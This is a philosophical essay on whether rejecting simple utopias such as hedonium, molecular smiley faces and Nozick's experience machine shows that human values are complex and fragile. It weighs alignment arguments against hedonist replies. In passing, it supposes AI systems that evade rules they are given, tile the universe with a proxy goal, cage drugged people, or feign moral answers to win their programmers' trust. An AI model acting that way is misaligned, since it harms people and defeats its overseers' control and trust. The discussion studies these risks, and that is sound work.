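# Intuitive rejection of simple utopias as evidence for the complexity of human value

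## The simple utopias and the argument built on them

A simple utopia is an imagined future that is very good by one short standard, such as the total amount of pleasure, and has little else in it. Philosophers have long used such worlds to test theories of what makes a life good. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems goals that people would endorse, also use them to argue that human values are complex. They expect readers to reject these worlds, and they take the rejection as evidence that human values are too many and too detailed for anyone to write down briefly for a machine. Rejecting a world here means judging it bad, or far worse than it could be, whatever feeling goes with the judgement.

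### The cases

The best-known simple utopia comes from hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and then enforce, precisely and for ever, whatever moral principles you give it. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, the genie uses all available resources to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. Alignment writers call this "tiling", meaning that all available space is filled with copies of one small optimized pattern.

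Matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources is called hedonium (or "orgasmium" in older forum posts), a term that EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) reasoned that an AI trying to get the most pleasure from its resources would build minds without any faculty that pleasure doesn't require, perhaps leaving out memory, perception and language. It might also replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or have many minds share most of the same underlying machinery.

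Three more cases come from *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each starts with a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one.

- Leave out boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, and the mind finds one best experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Leave out the idea that feelings should be about something real, and the mind goes around feeling that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of this.
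- Leave out the value of conscious experience, and a machine makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this one is possible.

The molecular smiley faces began as an objection to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. He suggested that simple machines learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky repeats his earlier prediction that Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. His contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes how such a system would behave over time. While the AI is weak, it makes living people smile, and everyone concludes that the method works. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it makes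 the tiny faces instead.

The oldest case concerns one person's choice rather than the whole universe. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, describes a device that can give you any experience you like while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose two years of experiences at a time, and once inside you believe that it is all really happening. Anyone else can plug in too, so you need not stay out for their sake. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and thinks that you would not. In a 1989 version, he sharpened the question to whether plugging in would give you the best life, or one tied for best.

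The six worlds show somewhat different things. The hedonium world tests a theory that some philosophers hold, that pleasure is the only good. Nobody thinks this of smiles, and the world of smiley faces instead illustrates a machine optimizing a stand-in for what its makers wanted. The three worlds in *Value is Fragile* come from a nearly complete set of values with something missing, so they are better evidence about what happens when part of human value is left out than about how many parts it has.

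### From rejecting a world to a claim about values

The inference from these cases is usually brief. Muehlhauser and Helm write that our "intuitive negative reaction" to worlds of more or less maximal pleasure suggests that we value more than pleasure. Yudkowsky had reasoned the same way from a smaller case in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and told Yudkowsky that taking them would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them. From that refusal and a few like it, he concludes that he has many terminal values, which are things he values for their own sake, unlike instrumental values, which he values for what they bring. His list includes art, science, love, freedom and friendship, and he thinks none of them reduces to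 another. Philosophers call the general view that several irreducible things are good in themselves "value pluralism".

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. This world scores as high as any world can on some simple standard S.
2. We reject this world.
3. Our rejection reflects our values.
4. So S is not all that we value.
5. The same happens with every simple standard that anyone has tried.
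6. So our values are not simple.

The support for step 5 comes from repeating the test on other standards. In Muehlhauser and Helm's examples, a powerful optimizer told to minimize human suffering finds a way to kill everyone painlessly. Told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it does better by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building the world they now want. Nozick similarly modifies his experience machine several times. He adds a transformation machine, which makes you the sort of person you want to be, and a result machine, which produces whatever results you would have produced in the world. He still finds something missing, and suggests that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality. Yudkowsky, at least, addresses these arguments to people who propose a single rule for a superintelligence to follow. In *Fake Utility Functions*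 he describes such proposals as a whole class of fast wrong solutions that he kept encountering.

Opponents have objected to almost every step. Hibbard's reply about the smiley faces disputes step 1, denying that a good recognizer of human happiness would give a molecular picture a high score. Others deny step 2, or at least question who its "we" includes. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in an essay from his series on otherness and control, points out that a decent number of people endorse repeating the best experience forever, or having it inside a machine. They include several of his friends, though he admits that his social circles are strange. The forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* goes further, expressing about 75% confidence that some form of the project is worthwhile. Anecdotes like these show that the rejection is not universal, but experiments are needed to find out how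 common it is.

Most of the disagreement, though, is over step 3, the claim that the rejection reflects our values. A hedonist can say that we reject the hedonium world by mistake. A psychologist can say that we reject it for reasons unrelated to what it contains, such as attachment to the lives we already have. We might also come to accept some simple standard in reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles have been adjusted until they fit together. Today's rejection would then be evidence of our present opinions, but weaker evidence of the values we would settle on.

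Nozick anticipated part of this. He asks readers who say they would plug in to check whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they then talked themselves out of it by reasoning that only experiences can matter. If they decide the case by applying that theory, their answer can't test it. The warning is fair, but a first impulse can also be wrong, and the thought experiment gives us no way to tell when it is.

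If steps 1 to 3 hold, step 4 follows. Someone who valued only S would rank no world above the one that scores highest on S, but we do. This assumes that rejecting a world means ranking another above it, not just finding it odd. Step 6 is a much weaker inference, because it goes from the short standards people have tried to all short standards, and because a list of two or three goods is also a short standard.

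### Complexity and fragility

The word "simple" in the argument has an exact counterpart in computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces it. Take two strings of thirty-two characters:

- abababababababababababababababab
- t8w0zq5nb3kx71vdm6ry2hj9pc4uf0ga

A program for the upper string needs to contain little more than "write ab 16 times", so the string is compressible. The lower string has no evident pattern, so the shortest program for it probably contains the whole string and prints it, which would make it incompressible. Switching to another programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is.

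To apply this to values, we can treat them as a function V that takes a complete description of a possible world and returns a number for how good that world is. Complexity of value is the thesis that no short specification captures what humans value, which here means that every program computing V is long. LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, has a wiki entry, *Complexity of value*, that describes it as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity.

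A goal can be short in English but long as a program, which complicates the argument more than brief statements of it suggest. "Maximize pleasure" is two words, but Muehlhauser and Helm show that the result depends on how the programmer defines "pleasure". If it means the activity that certain regions of the human brain add to a sensation to make it pleasant, the optimizer might apply as much of that activity as possible to people lying immobile on the ground. If it means any reward signal, including one in a digital mind, the optimizer might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it can. A hedonist would have to specify which of these, if either, is the pleasure that matters, and the full answer might not be short.

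A short program that computes V would refute the complexity thesis, but nobody can confirm the thesis in a comparable way, because no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity. Its defenders therefore have to argue from failed candidates, as in step 5, or from what we know about the origins of human values.

Fragility of value is the different claim that optimizing a specification that misses a small part of human values could yield a future of almost no worth. Let V′ be such a specification of human values V, and let w′ and w* be the worlds that score highest on V′ and V, respectively. If a world with nothing of value in it scores zero on V, the claim is that V(w′) may be close to zero even though V′ is close to V, while V(w*) is enormous. LessWrong compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to a person 90% similar to your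 friend.

Some versions of the thesis are stronger than others. The LessWrong entry says that losing a small part of our values could lead to results that most of us would now find unacceptable, but an unacceptable future can still contain a good deal of value. *Value is Fragile* makes the stronger claim that more than one "single blow" would destroy all of the future's value, though not every one would. Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, observes that boredom, contact with reality and consciousness are rather specific things to leave out.

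Values could also be complex without being fragile. If the value of a world were the sum of a hundred equal goods that didn't interfere with one another, the specification would be long, but an optimizer that ignored one good would lose only about a hundredth of the total. So even if all six steps of the argument succeed, showing that values are fragile requires a separate argument.

### What people value and what is valuable

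Step 6 is about our values. Whether goodness itself is simple is another question, and writers on both sides often slide between the two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure or pain motivates us, from ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure has worth. Jeremy Bentham held both, but a person can hold one without the other. An ethical hedonist can therefore accept every step of the argument and keep her theory. She can grant that people want truth, novelty and real friendship for their own sake, so that a faithful description of human preferences would be very long, and still hold that only pleasure is worth having.

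Getting from step 6 to a conclusion about goodness requires another premise, and Nozick and Yudkowsky would supply different ones. Nozick explicitly rejects desire as the standard. In the 1989 text he says that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. On this view, our reluctance to plug in is a response to something valuable, and a hedonist will answer that the response is mistaken. Yudkowsky comes close to supplying the missing premise in *Value is Fragile*, where he argues that any criterion for improving on human morals would exist physically in human brains and nowhere else. If he is right, no simple goodness exists apart from our complicated values, and the hedonist can no longer give that answer. But that is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, and imagining a tiled universe does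 nothing to establish it.

The LessWrong entry is more cautious on this point. It allows that one could coherently suppose that only some human values are morally relevant and that those form a manageable set. Muehlhauser and Helm stay out of the metaethical debate. They claim only that we have not yet found a moral theory that would produce a universe we want if someone enforced it everywhere. That may be all that matters to a designer who wants a machine to give people what they want, but one who wants it to do what is right still has to answer the hedonist.

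### Rejection without disgust

People similarly confuse judging a world to be bad with being disgusted by it. Revulsion here means felt disgust at a described world. It can cause someone to reject that world, but people can also reject a world without feeling revulsion, or feel revulsion without rejecting it.

Yudkowsky describes the futures in *Value is Fragile* as dull and pointless, the sort of thing "whose loss you wouldn't mourn", rather than as disgusting. A machine that makes discoveries in an empty universe is not repellent, and readers who reject that world seem to do so because they find nothing in it to care about. Other descriptions invite a stronger reaction. The LessWrong entry warns of AI turning us into "blobs of perpetual orgasm", Nozick calls the person in the tank an indeterminate blob, and the name "orgasmium" is unlikely to encourage calm reflection.

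The wording matters for step 3. If readers reject a world because bodies in vats disgust them, a cleaner description of an equally pleasant world should weaken their rejection, and their original reaction would then be poor evidence about what they value. This worry applies less to the replayed experience and the unwitnessed discoveries, though readers might still misjudge them for other reasons. A hedonist might also feel as queasy as anyone about a galaxy of hedonium and still judge it the best outcome available.

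## The case that rejection reveals many irreducible values

Philosophers criticized the life of pure pleasure long before anyone called it orgasmium. In Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold Fowler, 1925), Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would and that he would need nothing else. They had already agreed that anyone who has the good lacks nothing, so Socrates removes everything except pleasure from this life to see whether Protarchus misses any of it.

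Without intelligence, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. He could not recall past enjoyment without memory, recognize present enjoyment without true opinion, or look forward to more without the power to calculate. Socrates compares this to the life of a mollusc or an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer. They then consider a life of perfect knowledge with no pleasure or pain, and Protarchus doesn't want that either. He thinks everyone would prefer a life combining the two, and they conclude that pleasure by itself is not the good.

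In *The Jellyfish's Pleasures*, Katharine O'Reilly argues that Plato chose the mollusc carefully, though some scholars have read it as little more than an insult to hedonists. She thinks it is a jellyfish, which ancient writers placed barely above plants, and that Plato uses it to show that a life without thought could not be the most pleasant life. The jellyfish undergoes the bodily process that would normally please an animal, but it cannot register the result as pleasure, so its life isn't pleasant for it.

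If O'Reilly is right, the passage is a weaker argument against hedonium than it first seems. The minds that Bostrom imagined might also lack memory and language, but by definition they feel as much pleasure as possible. A hedonist could agree with Plato that pleasure requires some awareness and still hold that only pleasure matters. Later writers still used Plato's method of giving someone one supposed good in full, removing everything else, and asking whether anything is missing.

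### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm apply this method to whole moral theories. They call their genie a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that follows orders to the letter, in one version polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie can reshape reality by methods nobody expects, but it recognizes only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps. Declining to answer is also unsafe, because if you have no consistent principles ready when the genie returns, it permanently adopts the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

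The thought experiment grew out of a familiar pattern in ethics, in which defenders of each theory find repugnant consequences in the others. Hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as possible, implies that you ought to plug into the experience machine. A theory based on strict duties might imply that if you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, you should not stop to save a car crash victim. Muehlhauser and Helm call this pattern a merry-go-round, and they use the genie to ask what would happen if it stopped at one theory for ever.

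They infer from our negative reaction to the pleasure-filled universe that we value more than pleasure, and then consider other theories. They argue that a powerful optimizer built to satisfy desires would rewire people rather than serve them. Each person's desires are inconsistent and can conflict with other people's, so it is more efficient to give everyone the same easily satisfied desire. Rules have problems too. If a rule stands outside the machine's goals, the machine will look for a way around it. If the rule is one of the goals, somebody has to define its terms, and "harm" is about as hard to define as "pleasure".

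They admit they cannot show that every theory fails. They name thirteen they have not examined, including several forms of Kantian and virtue ethics, and invite readers to try these. The failures they describe have different causes. A machine that painlessly kills everyone has minimized suffering, so anyone who rejects the result has a reason to think that reducing suffering isn't all that matters. The case of the rewired people is less clear, because a desire theorist can reply that she meant the desires people already have. A machine that evades its rules raises a problem of control, which would exist even if the rules expressed a single simple value.

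Muehlhauser and Helm look to cognitive science for stronger evidence. They describe a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenters then gave each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Very few of the men noticed. The rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One man who had picked a solemn-faced woman said of the other, "I like her smile." In another case, researchers showed the word "walk" to only the right hemisphere of a patient whose two hemispheres no longer communicated. He got up and, when asked why, said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

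Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that we infer our own desires much as we infer other people's, and often get them wrong. This is good evidence that values are hard to specify, but not that they are complex, since a person could be just as ignorant of a simple value. It is also a problem for their first argument, because if people invent reasons for preferring a photograph, they may be equally mistaken about why they reject a universe of hedonium.

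Their evidence for complexity itself comes from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. In primates, the firing rates of certain neurons represent the value the animal expects from each available action. At least two processes produce these values. A "model-free" process favors actions that brought rewards before, while a "model-based" process works from a picture of the outcome the animal wants. The brain may also combine separate values for an object's many properties, and it adjusts the total according to what the person is paying attention to and what they believe they own.

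Muehlhauser and Helm infer from this that human values are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify". The mechanism is certainly complicated, but it can still serve a single end, and a hedonist might point out that these neurons place all the options on one scale. Yet options on the same scale need not be valued for the same reason, since a shop can price bread and books in the same currency. The recordings are compatible with people having either one basic value or many.

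### Whether the goods reduce to one another

The American philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, justice, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky cites Frankena's *Ethics* (1973) in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He gives the list a larger role in his article on the complexity of value for Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose pages LessWrong now hosts.

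Yudkowsky notes that the list has more than one item, and that many of the items seem to have no simple definition that would separate their valuable forms from their worthless ones. The second point matters more for complexity, because two dozen undefined words would still be a short specification. He believes that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python code, but he accepts that proving this would require a settled account of what moral claims are about.

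A hedonist can reply that everything else on the list is a route to happiness. People want freedom, on this view, because free people tend to be happier. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky tests such claims by looking for third alternatives, or other ways to get the same happiness. An optimizer with little power might well give people more freedom, since that would make them slightly happier. An optimizer that could rebuild the world would have far better options, and he thinks it would create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Someone who valued freedom only as a means to happiness would be content with this, so if you would still miss the freedom, you value it for more than the happiness it brings.

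Yudkowsky reasons the same way in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, where he refuses the discovery pill even though he grants that it would be more fun than the science.

The test shows why an ordinary correlation between freedom and happiness proves little. We see freedom promote happiness in a world where nobody has a better method, so we can't conclude that a happiness maximizer would keep freedom. But the last step depends on how we would feel about a world without freedom, which is another judgement about an extreme case. Anyone who distrusts our reaction to hedonium has the same reason to distrust that judgement.

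The Arbital article uses an imaginary conversation to show how much a single item might contain. You want an AI to bring about worthwhile happiness, and it keeps offering proposals:

1. It offers a universe full of tiny Q-learning algorithms, which are simple programs that learn from numerical rewards, all receiving high rewards.
2. After an explanation and several sets of labeled examples, it offers a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center.
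3. After more explanation, it offers a human in a holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that simulates any environment.
4. You explain that you want people to have true beliefs and real relationships. The AI asks what makes a human relationship a good one.

Each correction adds something that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones. If there are enough such corrections, worthwhile happiness consists of many independent facts that no short rule generates. Yudkowsky compares specifying it to writing by hand a rule that recognizes pictures of cats. Computers now recognize cats reliably, but they learned to from examples, and programmers still could not have written the rule themselves.

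He calls the conversation "a very bad example" that may still convey an important intuition, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the AI's questions have new answers. A hedonist would have stopped after the first or second proposal. Even someone who insisted on true beliefs and real relationships could suspect that a few more questions would complete the specification. The dialogue helps us imagine a long specification, but it doesn't provide evidence that the specification really is long.

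### Why evolution would leave us with many values

Some of that evidence comes from human origins and would hold even if nobody had ever imagined a simple utopia. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky starts from the fact that natural selection favors genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. Selection did not make this criterion the single goal of the humans it produced. No human even had the concept before the twentieth century.

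Creatures that cared only about reproducing are possible in principle. They would eat because they knew they needed food to reproduce, and they would not bother with sex that involved birth control. Yudkowsky thinks evolution could not produce them because it works by small changes to what already exists. For millions of years, animals learned from rewards but could not foresee distant consequences. An animal could not reason that eating fatty food in autumn would help it survive the winter and breed in spring. Evolution could only favor brains that found such food rewarding, and it did the same for sex, nest building, helping siblings and many other things that usually led to more descendants.

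When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. Replacing those rewards with a single desire for fitness would have taken a complete redesign. People therefore kept wanting the old things even where these no longer had anything to do with reproduction. Yudkowsky, who writes that one goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", gives the examples of chocolate, sex with birth control, and Bach on a CD.

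This evolutionary history gives us a reason to expect many separate drives, whatever we think of hedonium, and explains why they might not fit a neat formula. But Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, has questioned whether these drives determine what our values are. A hedonist can also accept the whole history and say that evolution made many things pleasant and that we want each of them for the pleasure. To answer that, Yudkowsky would have to return to cases like the discovery pill, where someone wants the thing even when it brings no extra pleasure.

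Boredom is a more detailed example. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the most important human qualities. He thinks that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. Other people regard boredom as a useful tool rather than a value. Any agent has to divide its effort between trying new options (exploration) and using the best option it has found (exploitation). If a sensible division always produced something like boredom, every intelligent agent would have it, and we would not need to list a love of novelty as a separate value.

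Yudkowsky replies with the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it puts a lot of resources into finding better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As the search yields less, it shifts resources to production, and eventually it only repeats the best known method. Unlike this machine, people want a steady supply of new experiences. Their love of novelty therefore goes beyond what efficient exploration requires, and Yudkowsky concludes that they value novelty for its own sake. He imagines aliens without this value spending all their time on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, perhaps while unconscious machines search for a better one.

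Human boredom is also selective in ways that would be hard to write down. We don't tire of breathing, or of learning from evidence by the same general procedure. But playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be unbearable, even if the pixels changed color each time. Yudkowsky suggests, as a first approximation, that we want novelty at a level between basic processes such as breathing and general ones such as thinking. To give us the right amount of novelty, a machine would have to identify which differences count as new.

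One commenter on the essay doubts that people in general feel this way, since many seem happy to repeat whatever brings them money and status, and often want even a new car for the status. Another replies that such lives still vary much more from year to year than a repeated video game does. Both may be right, since a person can want some novelty without wanting the constant new insights that Yudkowsky has in mind. His argument about efficient search requires only a preference for some novelty, but that preference may not be terminal, since people might avoid repetition simply because it becomes unpleasant.

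### How rarely strings compress

The Arbital article offers a mathematical reason to expect every simple theory of value to fail, which is that most strings do not compress. The proof is a matter of counting. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. To save k bits on one of them, we need a program of n − k bits that prints it. Only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs have that length, and each prints at most one string, so the share of strings that we can shorten in this way is at most

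2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 1 / 2ᵏ

If we save 10 bits, the share is 1 in 1,024. Counting all the shorter programs too would roughly double it, which doesn't affect the argument.

The article says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This is true but greatly understates how rare such strings are, because 1 in 1,024 is the figure for saving 10 bits. Saving 10 bytes means saving 80 bits, which is possible for about 1 in 2⁸⁰ strings, or one in 1.2 million billion billion. Only about 1 in 2⁷⁹²⁰ could be compressed to 10 bytes, the length of a really elegant principle.

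Yudkowsky infers from this that we should strongly expect any clever reduction of human values to fail, even before we look at its details. His examples of failed reductions include Bentham's appeal to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to explain all human value as a drive to compress sensory information.

The inference assumes that a specification of human values resembles a string drawn at random, with every string of that length equally likely, but human values did not arise that way. Many of the strings that people deal with, including ordinary English text, compress well. Some strings that look random also have short descriptions. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of π. The counting argument establishes only that most possible strings are incompressible, so Yudkowsky needs a separate reason to think that human values contain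 no large pattern. His best reason is their evolutionary history, and the mathematics adds little support of its own.

Yudkowsky describes one way human values could be compressible. A short program might rerun whole evolutionary histories, create a hundred billion intelligent species, and pick out one that resembles humanity. Human values would then have low Kolmogorov complexity in the strict sense. He excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings. He also excludes programs that learn what to value by studying people. He therefore defends the narrower claim that nobody has an acceptable way to write a short, direct description of a good future, rather than a claim about the shortest possible program.

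Yudkowsky supports this by comparing values with knowledge. Much of what we need to discover facts comes down to a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses and those that fit the evidence. Natural selection favored ancestors who could find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and because those tasks drew on the same principles, their descendants could work out general relativity. He thinks values don't reduce to a few principles in this way, so a machine that behaved well on a varied set of moral problems could still fail on a sufficiently different one.

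This prediction seems testable, but good moral answers from a machine would not be enough to change Yudkowsky's mind. If an AI seemed to produce correct answers from nowhere, he would think it much more likely that it was giving the answers that made its programmers trust it than that it had found a simple core of morality. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means a critic would also have to show how the machine arrived at its answers.

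Yudkowsky's more recent case for the danger of AI depends less on any of this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares argue mainly that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the goals that result. They use evolution again, but now as an example of training that missed its target. Selection for getting enough calories left people with a taste for sweetness, which they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. The book still describes a world much like the simple utopias, in which a chatbot trained to delight its users ends up keeping drugged people in cages. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to illustrate where a machine's goals might lead, but their main argument would apply even if human values were simple, because training could miss a simple target too.

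## The case that pleasure is enough and the rejection is mistaken

Hedonists can draw on an argument from the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who was not a hedonist himself. In *The Nature of Existence*, he compared a human life with an "oyster-like" one that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. As Kraut (2017) recounts in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, the human life lasts a million years and can hold as much knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure as you like. McTaggart still thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he did not think their repugnance refuted it.

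### McTaggart's oyster

The reasoning requires only multiplication. Suppose that a year of the human life is worth h and a year of the oyster's life is worth e, where e may be tiny but is more than zero. After n years the oyster has accumulated n × e, which exceeds the human's total once

n > 1,000,000 × h / e

If one human year is worth a billion oyster years, the oyster's life exceeds the human's in total value after 10¹⁵ years. McTaggart added that the oyster's life would eventually be a million times better, which would take 10²¹ years on these figures.

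This calculation doesn't require pleasure to be the only good. McTaggart himself thought personal affection was the most valuable thing in the world. He also held that generous acts are good and selfish ones evil even if nobody ever recognizes them as such (McTaggart 1908). His argument is therefore a problem for value pluralists too. If they measure love, knowledge and pleasure on one scale, and every bit of pleasure adds the same amount, they have to agree that enough faint pleasure outweighs any finite quantity of the rest. They don't have to agree that hedonium is the best use of a given universe, because the same resources might yield more value in other forms.

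Roger Crisp's 1997 version of the case turns it into a personal choice. You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at seventy-seven. You can instead have the life of an oyster, whose mild pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath, for as long as you want. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* recommends the oyster, and derives this from three principles:

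1. If you improve every day of a life and add more good days at the end, you make the life better.
2. If one life has a million times the total utility of another, a million times the average per day, and a more equal spread, it is the better life.
3. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The post gives Haydn 100,000 units of utility a day, which for a hedonist means pleasure, and gives the oyster 0.1. On these figures the oyster's total passes Haydn's after 77 million years. The argument that this makes the oyster's life better starts with an improved version of Haydn's life, in which each day is slightly more pleasant and there are an immense number of extra days that are only just worth having. This life is better than Haydn's real one, by the principle about adding good days. But the extra days pull its average pleasure down almost to zero, so an oyster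 that lives for ever has an average and a total more than a million times higher. The oyster's life is therefore better than the improved life, and so better than Haydn's real one.

One reader commented that this only shows that four plausible claims can't all be true, the fourth being that Haydn has the better life. The reader finds the principle about totals and averages the least plausible. That seems reasonable, because the principle assumes that a life with enough extra pleasure must be the better one, and people who choose Haydn don't believe that.

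Kraut also rejects McTaggart's conclusion, and considers several ways in which adding up the oyster's pleasures might go wrong. The oyster has no conception of itself as lasting from one day to the next, so perhaps its pleasures never add up to a larger good for it. Perhaps its pleasure stops doing it any good after a few years. Or each year might add less than the year before, so that the total approaches a limit. If each year added half as much as the last, for example, the total would never reach twice the value of the first year.

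Kraut prefers to say that the best human goods belong to a higher order, so enough of them outweighs any amount of oyster pleasure. Similarly, a student who writes many C papers never becomes a better student than one who writes fewer A papers. Kraut thinks our experience of these goods makes this self-evident, with no further explanation needed. McTaggart's defenders will find this unsatisfying because it relies on the reaction they asked us to question.

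The other three replies would do little to discredit hedonium. They concern how pleasure adds up within one life, whereas hedonium consists of a vast number of minds. Some people doubt that identical copies add anything either. But hedonium's pleasure is also as intense as possible rather than faint, so a hedonist who defends it has an easier task than McTaggart did.

She can also suggest why we get such cases wrong. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who points out that we imagine a billion years much as we imagine a million. He was defending what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are all excellent. Parfit (2016) agrees that people sometimes fail to grasp large numbers, as when they underestimate what natural selection can achieve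 in millions of years, but he denies that this is why most of us find the conclusion repugnant.

### Judging bliss from outside

Huemer also suggests that when we picture a life of uniform mild pleasure, we react partly to the boredom we would feel, though the creature living that life would feel none. We may misjudge hedonium in a similar way. A description of it covers the small size of the minds, the number of copies and the faculties they lack, but doesn't convey what being one of them would be like, which is the only thing about them that matters to a hedonist.

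In *Against Meta-Ethical Hedonism*, Carlsmith quotes an earlier passage in which he tried to convey this. He writes that if you could experience optimal pleasure, you would find it "roaring with life and laughter and victory and love", and something far beyond that, rather than like the state of a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip. He says in the same passage that he is not a hedonist. He objects to people who scorn pleasure without considering how good the best of it might be.

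This is a good reason to distrust a quick rejection of hedonium. It has less force against Nozick, whose machine offers experiences we already understand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, so people who refuse to plug in know roughly what they are turning down. They may refuse for another bad reason, such as status quo bias (a preference for whatever one already has), but not because the experience was described coldly.

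Carlsmith's description also raises a difficulty for hedonists. We feel victory and love about something, so a mind that felt them might need the memory, perception and language that Bostrom's pleasure-maximizing AI would leave out. Keeping those faculties would make the world less simple, but without them we don't know whether what remains would be anything like laughter or love.

Kraut makes the same point with an example. Suppose you are looking forward to hearing an orchestra with a unique sound, and someone gives you the pleasure of the concert without the sound. Kraut thinks you would be deeply disappointed, because much of what makes the experience good is the way the orchestra sounds. A hedonist could reply that if you had all the pleasure, you would feel no disappointment. But you can still ask beforehand which of the two experiences you would rather have.

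Kraut agrees with hedonists that well-being consists entirely of experiences, but he thinks an experience can be good because of the thoughts, memories, emotions and perceptions in it, not only because of its pleasure. Someone who takes this view could decide that she had underrated life in the experience machine and still reject a universe of hedonium.

He also claims to judge McTaggart's oyster from the inside, since he knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like. Nobody can claim this about hedonium, because nobody has felt the most intense pleasure possible. The complaint that we are judging from outside is therefore stronger when we reject hedonium than when we reject the oyster. It gives us a reason to be less confident in rejecting hedonium, but not a reason to think hedonium is best.

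### Knowing pleasure by feeling it

Some hedonists make the bolder claim that feeling pleasure is how we know that it is good. Sprigge (2000) holds that we get our idea of the intrinsically good from the impression of pleasure. Neil Sinhababu compares noticing that pleasure is good to noticing that the yellow of a lemon is bright, since we do both by looking inward at the experience.

Carlsmith calls this position meta-ethical hedonism and sets out the reasoning in three steps:

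1. We have a special kind of access to the value of pleasure, and we lack it for every other supposed value.
2. The usual doubts about how anyone could know objective moral truths don't apply to this kind of access.
3. So we are justified in believing in objective value, but only in the value of pleasure.

When you look at a ripe tomato, you can doubt that the tomato is there, but it is hard to doubt that you are having an experience of red. Hedonists want to say that it is just as hard to doubt the goodness of the pleasure you feel when you sink into a hot bath. Our belief that truth or freedom is good in itself lacks this support, because it comes from intuition, and people's intuitions about these things conflict. Sinhababu argues that this widespread disagreement discredits the ways people form most of their moral beliefs, leaving introspection on our own experiences as the only reliable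 method.

Carlsmith grants that we may be directly acquainted with how pleasure feels, but still thinks the argument fails. Suppose first that goodness is something over and above the natural world, where "natural" covers every descriptive fact, including facts about consciousness. By feeling pleasure, we then learn another descriptive fact but nothing about the extra property of goodness. On the standard version of this view, goodness has no effects on anything, so if eating bricks were good and pleasure were not, we would have the same feelings and beliefs we have now. Our belief that pleasure is good is then as doubtful as our other beliefs about value. The hedonist could propose a further mental faculty that detects goodness, but so could someone who thinks truth is valuable.

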